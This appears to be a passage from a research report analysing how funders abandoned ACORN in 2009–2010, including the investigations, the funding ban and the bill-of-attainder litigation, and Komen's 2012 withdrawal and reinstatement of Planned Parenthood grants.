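For other large donors, only totals over an unstated number of years are available. Truthdig listed $1.8 million from Mott, $1.4 million from Bank of America's foundation and $1.5 million from Citigroup's, and Ford had given nearly $2 million. Even if each donor had given its whole total in a single year, the documented losses would be about $13 million, leaving nearly $8 million unexplained. Marguerite Casey, smaller donors, state and city governments and lost dues must account for the rest, in unknown proportions.

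The federal ban directly explains only about an eighth of the drop. Common Sense Times, a blog critical of ACORN, predicted in October 2009 that the ban would hurt ACORN "some but not greatly," because 90% of its money was private. The Second Circuit later doubted ACORN's claim that losing federal funds could be a "corporate death sentence," because federal grants were only a tenth of its income.

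That argument has two problems. First, the ban had indirect effects, like those on the banks, and Lewis said she had initially underestimated its impact, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Acorn Sues Over Cut-Off of Federal Funds* (2009). Second, the 10% figure covers only part of the network. ACORN itself received no direct federal grants, as Gershon noted, but got federal money as a subcontractor for its affiliates. GAO's total for ACORN and potentially related organizations averages nearly $10 million a year, about four times the $2.5 million. NeighborWorks's 2008 payments to the housing affiliate were as large as ACORN's entire stated budget, so that budget must have left out most of the affiliate's money.

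The affiliates that depended on federal money could not operate for long without it. The ACORN Institute had 20 employees in September 2009 and two or three by mid-November. It had to cancel high-school equivalency classes for public housing residents partway through the course. Enrollment in ACORN's New York homebuyer classes fell from 100 people in September to seven in October. Bruce Dorpalen, who ran the housing affiliate's counseling programs, said the affiliate had "a little bit of resources to keep going," according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Acorn Workers Fear That Cuts Could Imperil Worthy Programs* (2009).

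ACORN tried to replace the money with small donations. Lewis wrote to donors, "We need your help to survive," and Kettenring reported a huge outpouring of online gifts but had no total. One person walked into the New Orleans office and donated a $100 bill. Replacing the federal money alone would have taken 25,000 gifts of that size each year.

### Closure and successor groups

Some of the largest state affiliates decided their best chance was to leave ACORN. The Texas affiliate reorganized in December 2009 as the Texas Organizing Project. California's became the Alliance of Californians for Community Empowerment in January 2010, saying that ACORN's problems were jeopardizing its work in the state. New York's became New York Communities for Change soon afterward, with many of the same staff. Each departure left the national organization with fewer members and less income.

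Urbina reported in *Acorn on Brink of Bankruptcy, Officials Say* (2010) that at least 15 of the 30 state chapters had disbanded over the previous six months and had no plans to re-form. By then, foundation grants had almost entirely stopped. On March 22, 2010, ACORN's spokesman, Kevin Whelan, announced that the board had decided to close the remaining state affiliates and field offices by April 1 and then wind up the national organization.

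The next day Lewis told a radio interviewer, "We're not dead, yet," and also said that "vindication doesn't pay the bills," as KPBS's *CEO Says ACORN 'Isn't Dead Yet'* (2010) reported. By then Gershon had ruled twice that the ban was unconstitutional, but the government was appealing and no money had arrived. An appeals court reversed her that August.

On November 2, 2010, ACORN filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, in which a court-supervised trustee sells an organization's assets to pay its creditors. One of the biggest creditors was the developer Forest City Ratner, which was still owed the $1 million it had lent, according to Massey (2010), in *Acorn files for bankruptcy*. The developer's emergency support had helped ACORN stay open longer, but it now had to seek repayment alongside the other creditors.

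The successor groups' fortunes depended heavily on whether they had local funders. The California group raised nearly $1 million from four California foundations, including the California Endowment. Its director, Amy Schur, hired a law firm specializing in nonprofits and added board members with expertise in accounting, finance and law, whereas ACORN's local boards had often consisted entirely of people from the neighborhoods they served. None of the big national foundations that had supported ACORN's affiliates had yet given her group money, but Schur expected to apply to the Ford Foundation and was confident that the national foundations would return.

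In Texas, the staff fell from 25 to 12, and the group gave up its offices and worked from a union hall in Houston. Needmor supported the Texas group and another that was reorganizing in Florida. Needmor's director approved of the successors' decision to recruit outside board members and managers, since running even a modest nonprofit takes skills that have to be learned. The housing affiliate survived under the name Affordable Housing Centers of America.

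Many of the new groups planned to avoid federal money, which Steve Kest, ACORN's former executive director, called a "flashpoint" in the attacks. Some, including California's, were also dropping services such as tax preparation, which federal grants had largely funded. The organizing work was therefore more likely to survive than the services, whose clients had to find help elsewhere.

### The argument over the foundations

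In April 2010, just after ACORN announced its closure, The Chronicle of Philanthropy asked several people who was to blame. ACORN's leaders blamed attacks from the right. Pablo Eisenberg called the foundations cowardly and said they had backed away "at just the wrong time." Rathke said funders had run "like roaches when the lights come on" and should have expected "a wild ride" when they first backed a group that helped poor people gain power. But Rathke had helped conceal the embezzlement, which gave several of those funders their reason to leave.

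The dates support only part of Eisenberg's criticism. Fear of the videos cannot explain why Annie E. Casey left in early 2009 or why Ford suspended its funding in 2008. His complaint about timing is stronger, because both foundations withdrew while ACORN was replacing its leadership and trying to improve its controls, when steady money would have helped most. Funders that left between September 10 and December 7, 2009, when Harshbarger published his report, are easier to accuse of acting too soon. But the ones that clearly left in that period were government bodies, banks and a union, and the union said it was waiting for the report.

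Ford's explanation was consistent. It cited inadequate financial controls in 2009, and after the closure it said it would consider grants to former affiliates that met its "high standards for fiscal responsibility, governance, and ethics." No former affiliate had yet applied. The timing of Ford's suspension leaves some doubt about its explanation. ACORN disclosed the embezzlement in June 2008, but Ford seems to have acted around October, when voter-fraud accusations were dominating the news and Needmor had just decided that ACORN's reforms were good enough. A large foundation could easily take four months to reach a decision about financial controls, but the publicity during those months could also have influenced Ford.

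The national foundations did not return after Harshbarger's report, but it is hard to infer much from that. He found no illegal conduct by the employees but criticized ACORN's management, so he did not resolve the concern that Ford, Mott and Marguerite Casey had raised. The announcement that ACORN would close came only 15 weeks after his report, which is little time for a foundation to review a grantee and get a decision from its board. ACORN may not have used that time well. Nonprofit Quarterly observed that it did not seem to be acting quickly on Harshbarger's recommendations, while its leaders talked a lot about the filmmakers and right-wing attacks.

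John Atlas's view that ACORN would have recovered without the videos is harder to test because it is counterfactual, but the speed of the collapse supports it. In August 2009 ACORN was smaller and poorer than before, but it still ran a national network and had persuaded prominent people to advise it. Seven months later it announced it was closing. Sonja Merchant-Jones, a former co-chairwoman of the Maryland chapter, also thought the Baltimore video had ruined 40 years of good work, though she added that ACORN might have been harder to bring down if it had dealt with its internal problems.

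ACORN needed funders to come back in order to recover, and there was little sign of that before the videos. It had already closed many of its offices, and the Service Employees International Union had sharply reduced its payments. Needmor is the only funder known to have left and then returned in the 15 months between the disclosure of the embezzlement and the first video, and its grants were small.

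## What investigators and courts found about ACORN

Most of the funders that left ACORN over the undercover videos did so before anyone had investigated the recordings. Three inquiries then examined them, and none found that the filmed employees had committed a crime. But those inquiries and a fourth, by GAO, lent support to what some foundations had been saying since 2008, that ACORN managed its staff and money badly.

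### The inquiries into the videos

The first report, which ACORN commissioned from Scott Harshbarger, came out on December 7, 2009. He found no pattern of deliberate lawbreaking by the staff in the videos (The Skanner News, 2009). The Washington Times (2009) reported that the inquiry took 11 weeks, that the people filmed were low-level employees or volunteers, and that the public had seen edited footage.

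Harshbarger was harder on ACORN's leaders. He blamed the employees' behavior on "longstanding management weaknesses," according to Nonprofit Quarterly's *An Independent Governance Assessment of ACORN*. He thought Wade Rathke and some other former leaders had pursued growth without understanding that ACORN needed basic governance and accountability, and that management had been too slow to reform after the embezzlement. He recommended that ACORN give up some of its political work. He did not examine the voter-registration accusations.

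Darrell Issa, a Republican congressman and one of ACORN's main critics, dismissed the findings the same day. In a statement published as the House Oversight Committee's *Shocking?* (2009), he questioned whether it was surprising that a report paid for by ACORN cleared it. The payment is a reasonable ground for caution, but Harshbarger's criticisms of ACORN were damaging enough that the Justice Department later quoted them against it at the Supreme Court, in *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition*, by Katyal, West and colleagues. Two prosecutors whom ACORN had not hired also agreed with Harshbarger about whether crimes had been committed.

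The first was the Brooklyn district attorney, who investigated the New York recordings for five months and found "no criminality," according to The Brad Blog's *CA A.G. Finds 'No Violation of Criminal Law'*. The Colorado Independent's *Calif. Attorney General* dates that announcement to March 2010 but attributes it to the state's attorney general.

The second was Jerry Brown, California's Democratic attorney general, whom the state's Republican governor had directed to investigate. Brown gave James O'Keefe and Hannah Giles immunity from prosecution in exchange for their complete California recordings. His report of April 1, 2010 drew on this raw footage, which makes it the best evidence on how the filmmakers edited the videos.

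California Attorney General Brown concluded that O'Keefe had "severely edited" the videos, according to his office's *Brown Releases Report Detailing a Litany of Problems with ACORN*. One San Diego employee had called the police. A San Bernardino employee had seen through O'Keefe's story and played along, claiming that she had murdered her abusive husband, though both of her former husbands were alive. A funder watching the San Bernardino video in September 2009 could not easily have known that she was making things up.

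Brown found no violation of criminal law in the recorded conversations but called some of ACORN's behavior "highly inappropriate." Legal Newsline's *Brown issues report critical of ACORN activities* reported that ACORN had probably broken state law by throwing 500 pages of confidential records into a trash bin. Brown also referred four possible cases of voter registration fraud in San Diego to local authorities. Because of the immunity deal, his office did not decide whether the filmmakers had broken California's privacy law, as Phelan (2010) noted in *O’Keefe and Giles may still face charges over ACORN tapes*.

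### Registration fraud and missing records

Some ACORN workers committed voter registration fraud. In December 2007, federal prosecutors in St. Louis charged eight canvassers with knowingly submitting applications that contained false information. All eight pleaded guilty, and their sentences included probation and, in at least one case, six months in prison. In the indictment, prosecutors said that ACORN had trained the canvassers to register voters properly, and they did not accuse the organization of wrongdoing. Courts convicted two more workers between October 2008 and May 2009, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit. Nevada charged ACORN itself, along with two employees.

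GAO counted 22 closed federal matters involving ACORN or potentially related organizations in fiscal years 2005 through 2009. The Justice Department handled eight. One was the St. Louis case, and prosecutors or the FBI closed the other seven without federal charges, usually because the evidence was weak. The Federal Election Commission handled five, which resulted in one penalty of $2,200 against Project Vote. The other nine were Labor Department matters, mostly small wage disputes, including one involving $59. The count leaves out investigations that were still open, and GAO warned that agencies might have missed some cases because they searched by name.

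The financial findings were worse for ACORN. GAO's final report, published on June 14, 2011, drew on reviews by inspectors general and internal auditors that covered $31.2 million of the $44.6 million in direct federal grants. All five agencies that had completed audits found problems, mainly poor records of how grantees had spent the money:

| Grant | Amount | What the auditors found |
|---|---|---|
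| Housing counseling (ACORN Housing Corporation) | $3.25 million | Incomplete support for $2.54 million in salaries |
| Lead removal (ACORN Associates) | $2.0 million | $1.2 million spent on unapproved purposes, including campaign services and fundraising |
| Fire prevention (ACORN Institute) | $450,484 | $160,797 in questioned costs, and a program only partly carried out |
| Foreclosure counseling (ACORN Housing Corporation) | $25.1 million | Late financial statements and incomplete client files |

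Missing paperwork does not prove that anyone stole money. In April 2011 NeighborWorks, which had made the foreclosure grant, accepted the housing affiliate's response to the problems its auditors had found. The use of the lead-removal grant is harder to excuse, since about 60% of the money went to things HUD had not approved.

GAO also compared the audits with the agencies' routine monitoring of nine grantees. In all but one case, the monitoring had missed what the auditors later found. The exception was HUD's lead-removal office, which had checked financial documents and visited the grantee. FEMA had about 50 staff, enough to monitor some 5,000 of the 14,000 grants it made each year. For the fire-prevention grant, it had reviewed only progress reports and work plans. A foundation that saw ACORN's long record of federal grants as a good sign was therefore relying on agencies that had rarely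 examined their grantees closely.

### What funders knew when they left

| Date | Finding | ACORN and its funders at the time |
|---|---|---|
| December 2007 | Prosecutors charge eight St. Louis canvassers | Six months before ACORN disclosed the embezzlement and the first known exits began |
| December 7, 2009 | Harshbarger finds no pattern of illegal conduct but weak management | Congress, several banks and the Service Employees union have already withdrawn or suspended support |
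| March 2010 | The Brooklyn district attorney finds no crime | ACORN announces its closure on March 22 |
| April 1, 2010 | California finds severe editing and no crime in the recordings | ACORN's deadline for closing its field offices |
| June 14, 2010 | GAO's preliminary report says monitoring generally missed problems | Several large state affiliates are operating under new names |
| June 14, 2011 | GAO's final report sets out the audit findings | ACORN has been in bankruptcy for seven months |

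Ford and the other foundations that cited financial controls or management left before these audits were available. They had to judge by the embezzlement, its concealment and whatever they had learned from their own dealings with ACORN. The audits later showed that their concern was justified, at least for the groups that handled federal money.

Funders that left over the videos in September and October 2009 had much less information. If they had waited until December, they would have learned that Harshbarger had found no pattern of illegal conduct, and by April they would also have learned about the call to the police and the invented murder. Some might still have left, because Harshbarger also confirmed that ACORN supervised its staff poorly. But their reason would have been bad management, which ACORN could try to fix, rather than an apparent willingness to help traffic children.

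The prosecutors' findings probably came too late to bring funders back. The docket of ACORN's lawsuit, which later reached the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, lists a letter from ACORN's lawyers about the "Dissolution of Acorn" on March 2, 2010, almost three weeks before the public announcement.

### The lawsuit over the funding ban

ACORN, the ACORN Institute and ACORN's New York housing company sued the federal government on November 12, 2009. The Center for Constitutional Rights, a legal advocacy group, represented them. They argued mainly that the ban on funding ACORN was a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named person or group without a trial.

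In England between the sixteenth and eighteenth centuries, bills of attainder condemned people accused of trying to overthrow the government, often to death, and stopped their heirs from inheriting. The US Constitution forbids such laws. Before ACORN's case, the Supreme Court had struck down only five laws on this ground, three aimed at people who had supported the Confederacy and two at suspected communists.

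The government did not dispute that Congress had singled out ACORN or that there had been no trial, so the case depended on whether the ban was a punishment. Courts use three tests to decide this. Under the historical test, judges compare the law with traditional punishments such as banishment. Under the functional test, they consider whether the law reasonably serves some purpose other than punishment, given how heavy a burden it imposes. Under the motivational test, they look for evidence that lawmakers meant to punish. Judges weigh the results together and can find that a law is a punishment even if not all three tests support that conclusion.

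On December 11, 2009, Judge Nina Gershon temporarily blocked the ban on federal funding for ACORN in the stopgap spending law that had taken effect in October. Congress then wrote similar bans into its full-year spending laws, and on March 10, 2010, Gershon declared them all unconstitutional.

Gershon (2010), in *Declaratory Judgment and Permanent Injunction*, conceded that it seemed implausible at first to call losing a chance at federal grants a punishment, since nobody has a right to a grant. But she saw a close parallel in *United States v. Lovett* (1946). Congress had cut off the salaries of three named government employees whom it suspected of subversion, and the Supreme Court called this a punishment even though they had no right to future government jobs. She distinguished a later case about students who lost federal aid for not registering for the draft, because they could regain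 it by registering, whereas ACORN could do nothing to lift the ban.

On the functional test, the government said that Congress wanted to protect taxpayers' money. Gershon replied that preventing future misconduct is one of the usual aims of punishment. Agencies already had procedures for suspending a contractor, immediately if necessary, and the government could not explain why ACORN needed different treatment from other contractors accused of serious misconduct. The ban's one-year length did not matter, because a year in jail is also a punishment.

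The government also pointed out that Congress had ordered GAO to investigate ACORN. Gershon found no connection between that investigation and the ban, which would have continued even if GAO had cleared ACORN. Senator Richard Durbin, who proposed the investigation, had opposed the ban, saying he had learned in law school that "first you have the trial, then you have the hanging."

As evidence of lawmakers' motives, she cited the ban's sponsor, Senator Mike Johanns, who had told colleagues that somebody had to go after ACORN. She said such remarks would not have been enough by themselves but supported her conclusion.

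### Why the appeals court reversed

A three-judge panel of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit unanimously rejected the bill-of-attainder claim on August 13, 2010. It disagreed with Gershon on all three tests.

The judges said that, historically, withholding money an agency has not yet paid out is nothing like prison or banishment. ACORN could continue all its activities but could not pay for them with federal money. They added that a temporary loss of funds may be more of an inconvenience than a punishment for a corporation. They thought *Lovett* was different because Congress had tried the employees in secret before cutting off their pay.

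The appeals judges also accepted that the ban served a purpose other than punishment. ACORN had admitted to serious mismanagement, and Congress could reasonably protect public money while investigations continued, then change the law if GAO's findings were favorable. Gershon had thought the ban too severe for that purpose, but the appeals judges considered even its wide reach reasonable because ACORN's network was so sprawling. They also concluded that a "smattering" of hostile speeches was not the unmistakable evidence of intent to punish that the Supreme Court requires.

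In applying the historical test, the judges noted that ACORN relied on federal money for only 10% of its income, a figure they took from Harshbarger's report. They therefore doubted that the ban's "direct consequences" were severe enough to be a punishment in themselves. They recognized that the ban might also alienate ACORN's supporters, but held that Congress must still be free to suspend funding to a mismanaged organization. As a result, their assessment of severity gave little weight to the ban's possible effect on the other 90% of ACORN's income. By the time they ruled, ACORN had already closed its field offices.

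The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit sent the case back to Gershon to consider ACORN's claims about due process and freedom of association, but she never ruled on them. ACORN and the ACORN Institute filed for bankruptcy in November 2010. In February 2011, the plaintiffs asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. Katyal and colleagues replied for the government that even a victory might not bring in enough money to change the two groups' plans to liquidate. On August 1, 2011, nearly a year after the appeals court ruled against them, the plaintiffs agreed to a dismissal that prevented them from bringing the same claims again.

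Gershon's rulings blocked most or all of the ban for only about four weeks in total. The first period lasted five days in December 2009, until the president signed a new spending law containing similar bans. The second lasted 23 days, until an appeals judge put her March ruling on hold. ACORN announced its closure during those 23 days. Congress extended the ban for most agencies through at least September 30, 2011, almost 11 months after ACORN filed for bankruptcy.

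### How the ban spread, and what that proves about contagion

The ban spread most clearly through the budget office's October 2009 memo, which extended it to the agencies' own grantees and contractors. The office also told agencies to withhold grants they had approved but not yet signed, and to suspend existing contracts where the law allowed. HUD did not pay for work that ACORN's affiliates had already done until Justice Department lawyers advised that the ban did not cancel binding contracts.

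The Environmental Protection Agency emailed news of the ban to nearly all its grantees and contractors. The city of New Orleans canceled a $75,000 award to ACORN's housing affiliate because of the ban, according to GAO. The city could have done this without changing its opinion of ACORN. Its exit was contagious in the sense that Congress's decision caused it, but because the money was originally federal, it could also count as part of Congress's own exit.

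The correction spread more slowly than the warning had. After Gershon's first ruling, the budget office told only the agencies' top lawyers. On March 16, 2010, Orszag (2010), *District Court ruling on appropriations provisions*, withdrew the October memo and asked agencies to inform their grantees. By May the office had added a note that the ban was back in force.

Uncertainty about which groups counted as affiliates probably gave the ban wider effects than its wording required. The full-year laws covered only ACORN and its subsidiaries at 24 of the 27 agencies they restricted, and kept the broader wording about affiliates and "allied organizations" for the other three. In April 2011 the Defense Department wrongly told its staff that its ban included affiliates and allies. HUD did not decide until July 2010 that ACORN's New York housing company was outside the ban. A bank that asked about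 the company in October 2009 would have waited nine months for an answer, so it would have been sensible to avoid the company in the meantime.

The evidence about private foundations is much weaker. Gershon accepted ACORN's claim that it had lost private money because donors feared being tainted by the ban, but she named no foundation. The appeals court agreed that such a law harms an organization's reputation with private donors.

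Both courts were deciding whether ACORN had standing, meaning a real enough injury to bring the case. ACORN had to show that the ban had damaged its reputation, but not that any particular donor would otherwise have stayed. The government objected that ACORN's own well-publicized misconduct had caused the damage. Gershon answered that the ban could be a cause even if the misconduct was another. That was enough to let the lawsuit proceed, but the ruling did not establish how many donors left because of the ban and how many because of the videos. Gershon also decided the case without a trial, so no foundation officer had to explain a funding decision under questioning.

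The courts' opinions include no board minute, letter or similar document from after October 1, 2009 in which a foundation gave the ban as a reason for leaving. Such evidence would be needed to show that the ban caused a particular foundation to leave. Ford and Annie E. Casey had left before the ban existed.

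## Komen in 2012: the decision to stop funding Planned Parenthood and its reversal

The foundations that stopped funding ACORN said little in public about their reasons. Komen's decision to stop funding Planned Parenthood is much better documented because it became a national dispute. Within a week, Komen's leaders had given several conflicting explanations, insiders had contradicted them, and Komen had reversed the decision.

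### What the grants paid for

Komen gave Planned Parenthood's affiliates about $680,000 in 2011 and $580,000 in 2010, according to HeraldNet's *Grants to Planned Parenthood halted* (2012). At least 19 of the 79 affiliates received money, which they spent on breast-health education, physical breast exams and mammogram referrals, largely for low-income women. Davis (2012) confirmed in *Karen Handel seeks to set the record straight on Komen, Planned Parenthood* that Planned Parenthood does not perform mammograms itself.

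Over five years, Komen's grants covered nearly 170,000 of the more than four million breast exams at Planned Parenthood's health centers, or about 4%, and roughly 9% of its mammogram referrals. The Associated Press (2012) noted that the government's medical advisers did not endorse these physical exams, although some women had discovered their cancer through them.

The grants were small for both organizations. Planned Parenthood received under 1% of the $102 million Komen gave in community grants in 2011, and that money was less than a tenth of 1% of Planned Parenthood's budget of about $1 billion. The grants mattered more locally. The affiliate in Nassau County, New York, got a quarter of its foundation funding from a $100,000 Komen grant in 2012, and its director said she could not have replaced it, according to Bangor Daily News' *Komen announces grants to Planned Parenthood* (2012).

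### Pressure from opponents of abortion

Komen began funding Planned Parenthood in 2005, and opponents of abortion objected from early on. They opposed any tie with the country's largest abortion provider, though all parties agreed that the grants paid for no abortions. Life Decisions International, an anti-abortion group, put Komen on its boycott list. The Archdiocese of St. Louis and several other Catholic dioceses asked Catholic groups to suspend their support, according to National Catholic Reporter's *Komen reverses decision, reinstates grants to Planned Parenthood*. In July 2011, Ohio's bishops steered Catholic fundraising away from Komen. Catholic News Agency (2011) reported that the bishop of Toledo wanted to avoid "even the possibility of cooperation in morally unacceptable activities" and also objected to Komen's openness to embryonic stem cell research.

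That December the Southern Baptist publisher LifeWay recalled pink Bibles it had been selling to raise money for Komen. Komen's board had discussed the new grant rules in November, so the recall could at most have strengthened a view the board already held.

It is unclear how much money this pressure cost Komen. Karen Handel, then its vice president for public policy, later said that the financial damage could have been "severe" and that local affiliates were panicking (The Daily Beast, *Former Komen Official Karen Handel Calls Planned Parenthood a Schoolyard Thug*, 2012). She had an interest in making the threat sound large, but John Hammarley, a former Komen communications adviser who disagreed with the decision, also described it as a response to pressure. He said officials had begun discussing ways to distance Komen from Planned Parenthood about a year earlier. He thought the board had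 come to believe that the issue would go away if Komen gave in, and he considered this short-sighted (International Business Times).

### The new rule and the people behind it

In September 2011 Representative Cliff Stearns, a Florida Republican who led a House investigations subcommittee, asked Planned Parenthood for documents covering more than a decade. He wanted to know whether it had improperly spent public money on abortions. Americans United for Life, an anti-abortion group, had given him a report containing many of the allegations and urged him to investigate. The inquiry had no timetable and had found nothing when Komen acted on it.

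Komen then adopted a rule that made applicants ineligible if they or their affiliates were under investigation "for financial or administrative improprieties by local, state or federal authorities." Mother Jones (2012) published that wording from a memo by Komen's president, Elizabeth Thompson. Under the rule, Planned Parenthood could not receive new grants until the House inquiry ended in its favor. The rule required only an open investigation, not evidence of wrongdoing, so a grantee's opponents could trigger it by persuading one official to investigate.

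Handel joined Komen in April 2011, after losing a race for governor of Georgia. During that campaign, she had said she did not support Planned Parenthood's mission because she was "pro-life." By her account, Komen's founder and chief executive, Nancy Brinker, immediately asked her to find a solution to the Planned Parenthood grants. She offered several options, and after months of heated argument Brinker and Thompson chose to end the funding. In her resignation letter, which National Review published, Handel wrote that the board received a detailed review in November and raised no objections.

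Three people with direct knowledge of the decision told Jeffrey Goldberg of The Atlantic that Komen adopted the rule as an excuse to drop Planned Parenthood and that Handel drove the effort, according to passages that Daily Kos reproduced. Another source told Goldberg that "the cart came before the horse." *Komen official quits after Planned Parenthood debacle* (Henry, 2012) reports that a source at headquarters told the Associated Press much the same. Facing South's *Komen VP who opposed Planned Parenthood a longtime foe of voting rights* (2012) reports that a Komen staff member wrote to The Huffington Post that Handel had personally devised the investigation criteria.

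All these sources were anonymous, and some may be the same people speaking to different reporters. Brinker said Handel had no significant role in the decision. Handel acknowledged a role, but said Komen had decided to revise its grant-making before she arrived.

Mollie Williams, Komen's top public health official, resigned right after the decision. Hammarley said Williams felt she could not honorably stay. Williams would not discuss Planned Parenthood, but said it would be a mistake for any organization to bow to political pressure. Brinker spoke of "an amazing consensus of opinion" on the board about the new criteria, but Williams was a staff member.

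Thompson called Cecile Richards, Planned Parenthood's president, with the news in December. Richards said it "wasn't even a conversation — it was an announcement." She wrote to ask for a meeting with Komen's board, and Planned Parenthood says the reply ignored her request. But Handel remembers ongoing discussions in which the two organizations exchanged draft public statements and their presidents agreed to keep the matter out of the press.

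Komen also told its affiliates in December. The Associated Press's source said a memo to them highlighted the effect on Planned Parenthood. But officials of the Phoenix affiliate said they had heard only that changes were possible and did not know that just one charity would be affected, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Komen vs. Planned Parenthood Fallout Will Make Cancer Group Work Harder* (2012).

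Handel gave The Daily Beast another reason for the decision, saying that several states had barred Planned Parenthood from receiving state money and that this made it ineligible under Komen's rules. Planned Parenthood answered that no state had barred it for wrongdoing, and that legislators set conditions that it sometimes chose not to meet. Richards complained in her letter to Komen that it had misrepresented Planned Parenthood's funding eligibility in some states, so Komen seems to have raised the point at the time. The point bears on exit contagion because, if it did influence the decision, exits by state governments gave Komen a formal ground for its own.

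### Penn State and other grantees under investigation

Goldberg reported that the rule had so far affected only one of the about 2,000 organizations Komen funded. Brinker denied that Komen had aimed the rule at Planned Parenthood and said it had affected other institutions too, according to KFF Health News' summary of her USA Today interview, *Komen Denies Cut In Planned Parenthood Funding Was Political*.

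The most awkward comparison was with Penn State, whose Hershey Medical Center had won a five-year, $7.5 million research grant from Komen in 2008. The grant was about 11 times what Planned Parenthood received from Komen in 2011. Since November 2011 the US Department of Education had been investigating whether Penn State had failed to warn its campus about crimes, after prosecutors charged Jerry Sandusky, a former assistant football coach, with sexually abusing children. Komen left the grant in place and had not answered Mother Jones' questions when the magazine published its story.

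The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the memo covered grant applicants and the Hershey grant was already running. Komen also let Planned Parenthood's existing grants continue. A new application from Penn State during the federal inquiry would have been a fair test, but none is on record.

Komen's treatment of Planned Parenthood is better evidence that the rule was flexible. Three of the 19 affiliates, in Colorado, California and Texas, were to keep their funding even though they belonged to the same organization under the same investigation. Brinker said this was because no one else in their areas offered these services to low-income women. That is a sensible reason to keep a grant, but it means Komen was weighing individual cases rather than applying a fixed rule. One of the three, in Orange and San Bernardino counties, gave a different explanation, saying it had secured $120,000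 for 2012 by signing an agreement just before the rule took effect.

### From January 31 to February 3

Komen had not publicly announced its decision when the Associated Press first reported it on Tuesday, January 31. Planned Parenthood responded the same day in *“Alarmed and Saddened” by Komen Foundation Succumbing to Political Pressure* (2012), announcing an emergency fund to replace the grants. It also announced a $250,000 gift from the foundation of Amy and Lee Fikes, a Dallas couple.

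That evening the cutoff was one of the most discussed topics on Twitter. Some users praised Komen, while others vowed never to donate to it again. Komen issued a short statement about its new criteria but did not return reporters' calls on Wednesday. Late that night it released a video in which Brinker promised the charity would "never bow down to political pressure."

The Associated Press (2012) reported that Planned Parenthood received more than $400,000 from 6,000 donors in the first 24 hours. By Thursday the total was $650,000, nearly a year's worth of Komen funding, and New York's mayor, Michael Bloomberg, had offered to match up to $250,000 in new gifts. Activists also pressured some of Komen's corporate sponsors.

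Members of Congress objected from the first day. On Thursday, 26 senators asked Brinker to reconsider, all of them Democrats except Bernard Sanders, an independent who caucused with the party (The Washington Times, 2012). Stearns's inquiry had also used government power, so by then politicians on both sides were pressing a private charity about its grants.

Opposition from Komen's own affiliates was probably harder to ignore. All seven in California said they were "strongly opposed" to the rule. The Arkansas affiliate complained that headquarters had not consulted affiliates, and argued that Komen should decide only after an investigation was complete (Nonprofit Quarterly's *State Affiliates Balk at Komen's Planned Parenthood Decision as Backlash Intensifies*, 2012). The Aspen affiliate in Colorado announced in a newspaper advertisement that it would defy the rule and keep funding its local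 Planned Parenthood partner (The Newtown Bee's *State Komen Affiliate Opposed Planned Parenthood Ruling From The Start*). The Phoenix affiliate emailed its 70,000 supporters to say it was urging headquarters to back down.

Komen's local affiliates ran the fundraising races and dealt with the donors. The Phoenix affiliate sent a quarter of what it raised to headquarters. Headquarters could set rules for the affiliates, but a long dispute with them would have put its own income at risk.

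On Thursday afternoon Brinker told reporters that Komen would not reconsider. She said donations to Komen had doubled since Tuesday. That two-day increase did not measure how many regular supporters meant to stop giving. Komen reversed the decision on Friday.

### Komen's changing explanations

| Date | Who spoke | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| January 31 | Leslie Aun, Komen's spokeswoman | The rule on investigations; Komen was making no judgment about Planned Parenthood |
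| February 1 | John Raffaelli, a board member | Fear that the Stearns inquiry would damage Komen's credibility with donors |
| February 2 | Brinker | The inquiry was only part of the reason; Komen also wanted fewer "pass-through" grants |
| February 2 | Thompson | The decision was unrelated to the inquiry |
| February 3 | Komen's reversal statement | A duty to donors not to fund organizations under investigation |
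| February 7 | Handel's resignation letter | Better service to women, and a need to distance Komen from controversy |

Komen used "pass-through grant" to mean a grant to an organization that sends patients elsewhere for the main service. Planned Parenthood fit that description because it referred patients elsewhere for mammograms. A Planned Parenthood spokeswoman replied that its doctors still managed the care of patients they referred, as a private gynecologist would (Los Angeles Times' *Susan G. Komen for the Cure founder defends Planned Parenthood decision*).

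Some of these reasons are compatible. A charity could adopt a rule about investigations because it feared losing donations, and also dislike referral grants. Thompson's statement is the hardest to reconcile with the rest, since she set out the rule on investigations in a memo.

Raffaelli's account is the most informative because he spoke on the record as a board member and what he said did not flatter Komen. In remarks to The New York Times, quoted in PressThink's *Interview as Train Wreck* (2012), he conceded that a congressional inquiry need not mean "a problem of substance," but said that to readers in a place like his hometown in Texas "it sounds really bad." By his account, the board thought that continuing to fund Planned Parenthood was about to become more damaging to Komen, though it had learned nothing bad about Planned Parenthood's breast exams.

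Handel later blamed Aun for the confusion. She said that Komen had planned to talk only about restructuring its grants and had never intended to mention investigations to the press. Aun answered that Komen had told her in early December to build the message around the investigation. She said that Handel had approved every word, and that she had checked with Handel again before speaking to the Associated Press. The December memo to affiliates also highlighted the investigations, which supports Aun's account if the agency's source described the memo correctly.

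### What the reversal promised

Brinker apologized on February 3 for "recent decisions that cast doubt upon our commitment to our mission," in a statement that TheBlaze's *Susan G. Komen Foundation Reverses Stance on Cutting Funding for Planned Parenthood* (2012) printed in full. She denied that Komen had acted for political reasons or to penalize Planned Parenthood. She said investigations would now disqualify a group only if they were "criminal and conclusive in nature and not political." Komen would continue existing grants, keep Planned Parenthood eligible for future ones and let affiliates decide what to fund in their communities.

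Komen's main concession was on eligibility. The promise about existing grants conceded little, because Komen had always meant to honor them. Under the old wording, an accusation could disqualify a grantee. The word "conclusive" in the new wording suggests that an investigation must end in a finding, so even an open criminal inquiry might not be enough. Stearns's inquiry plainly fell outside the new wording, as did the federal one at Penn State. But because a disqualifying investigation also had to be "not political," Komen still had to judge which investigations should count.

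Brinker promised Planned Parenthood no new money, and her statement did not mention pass-through grants, which she had called a central concern the day before. That evening Komen told PBS NewsHour that it was moving toward grants with measurable outcomes, though it would not necessarily stop funding referrals (*Questions Linger About Komen's Commitment to Planned Parenthood*, 2012). Planned Parenthood could reapply "for the time being." Eric Scheidler of the Pro-Life Action League, an anti-abortion group, was confused enough by this to advise supporters to hold back donations until they saw what Komen did.

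By April, Komen affiliates had awarded grants to at least 17 Planned Parenthood affiliates for the new fiscal year. *Komen quietly resumes Planned Parenthood funding* (2012) described these grants as comparable in number and value to those of the year before. The Aspen and Denver chapters in Colorado gave about $153,000.

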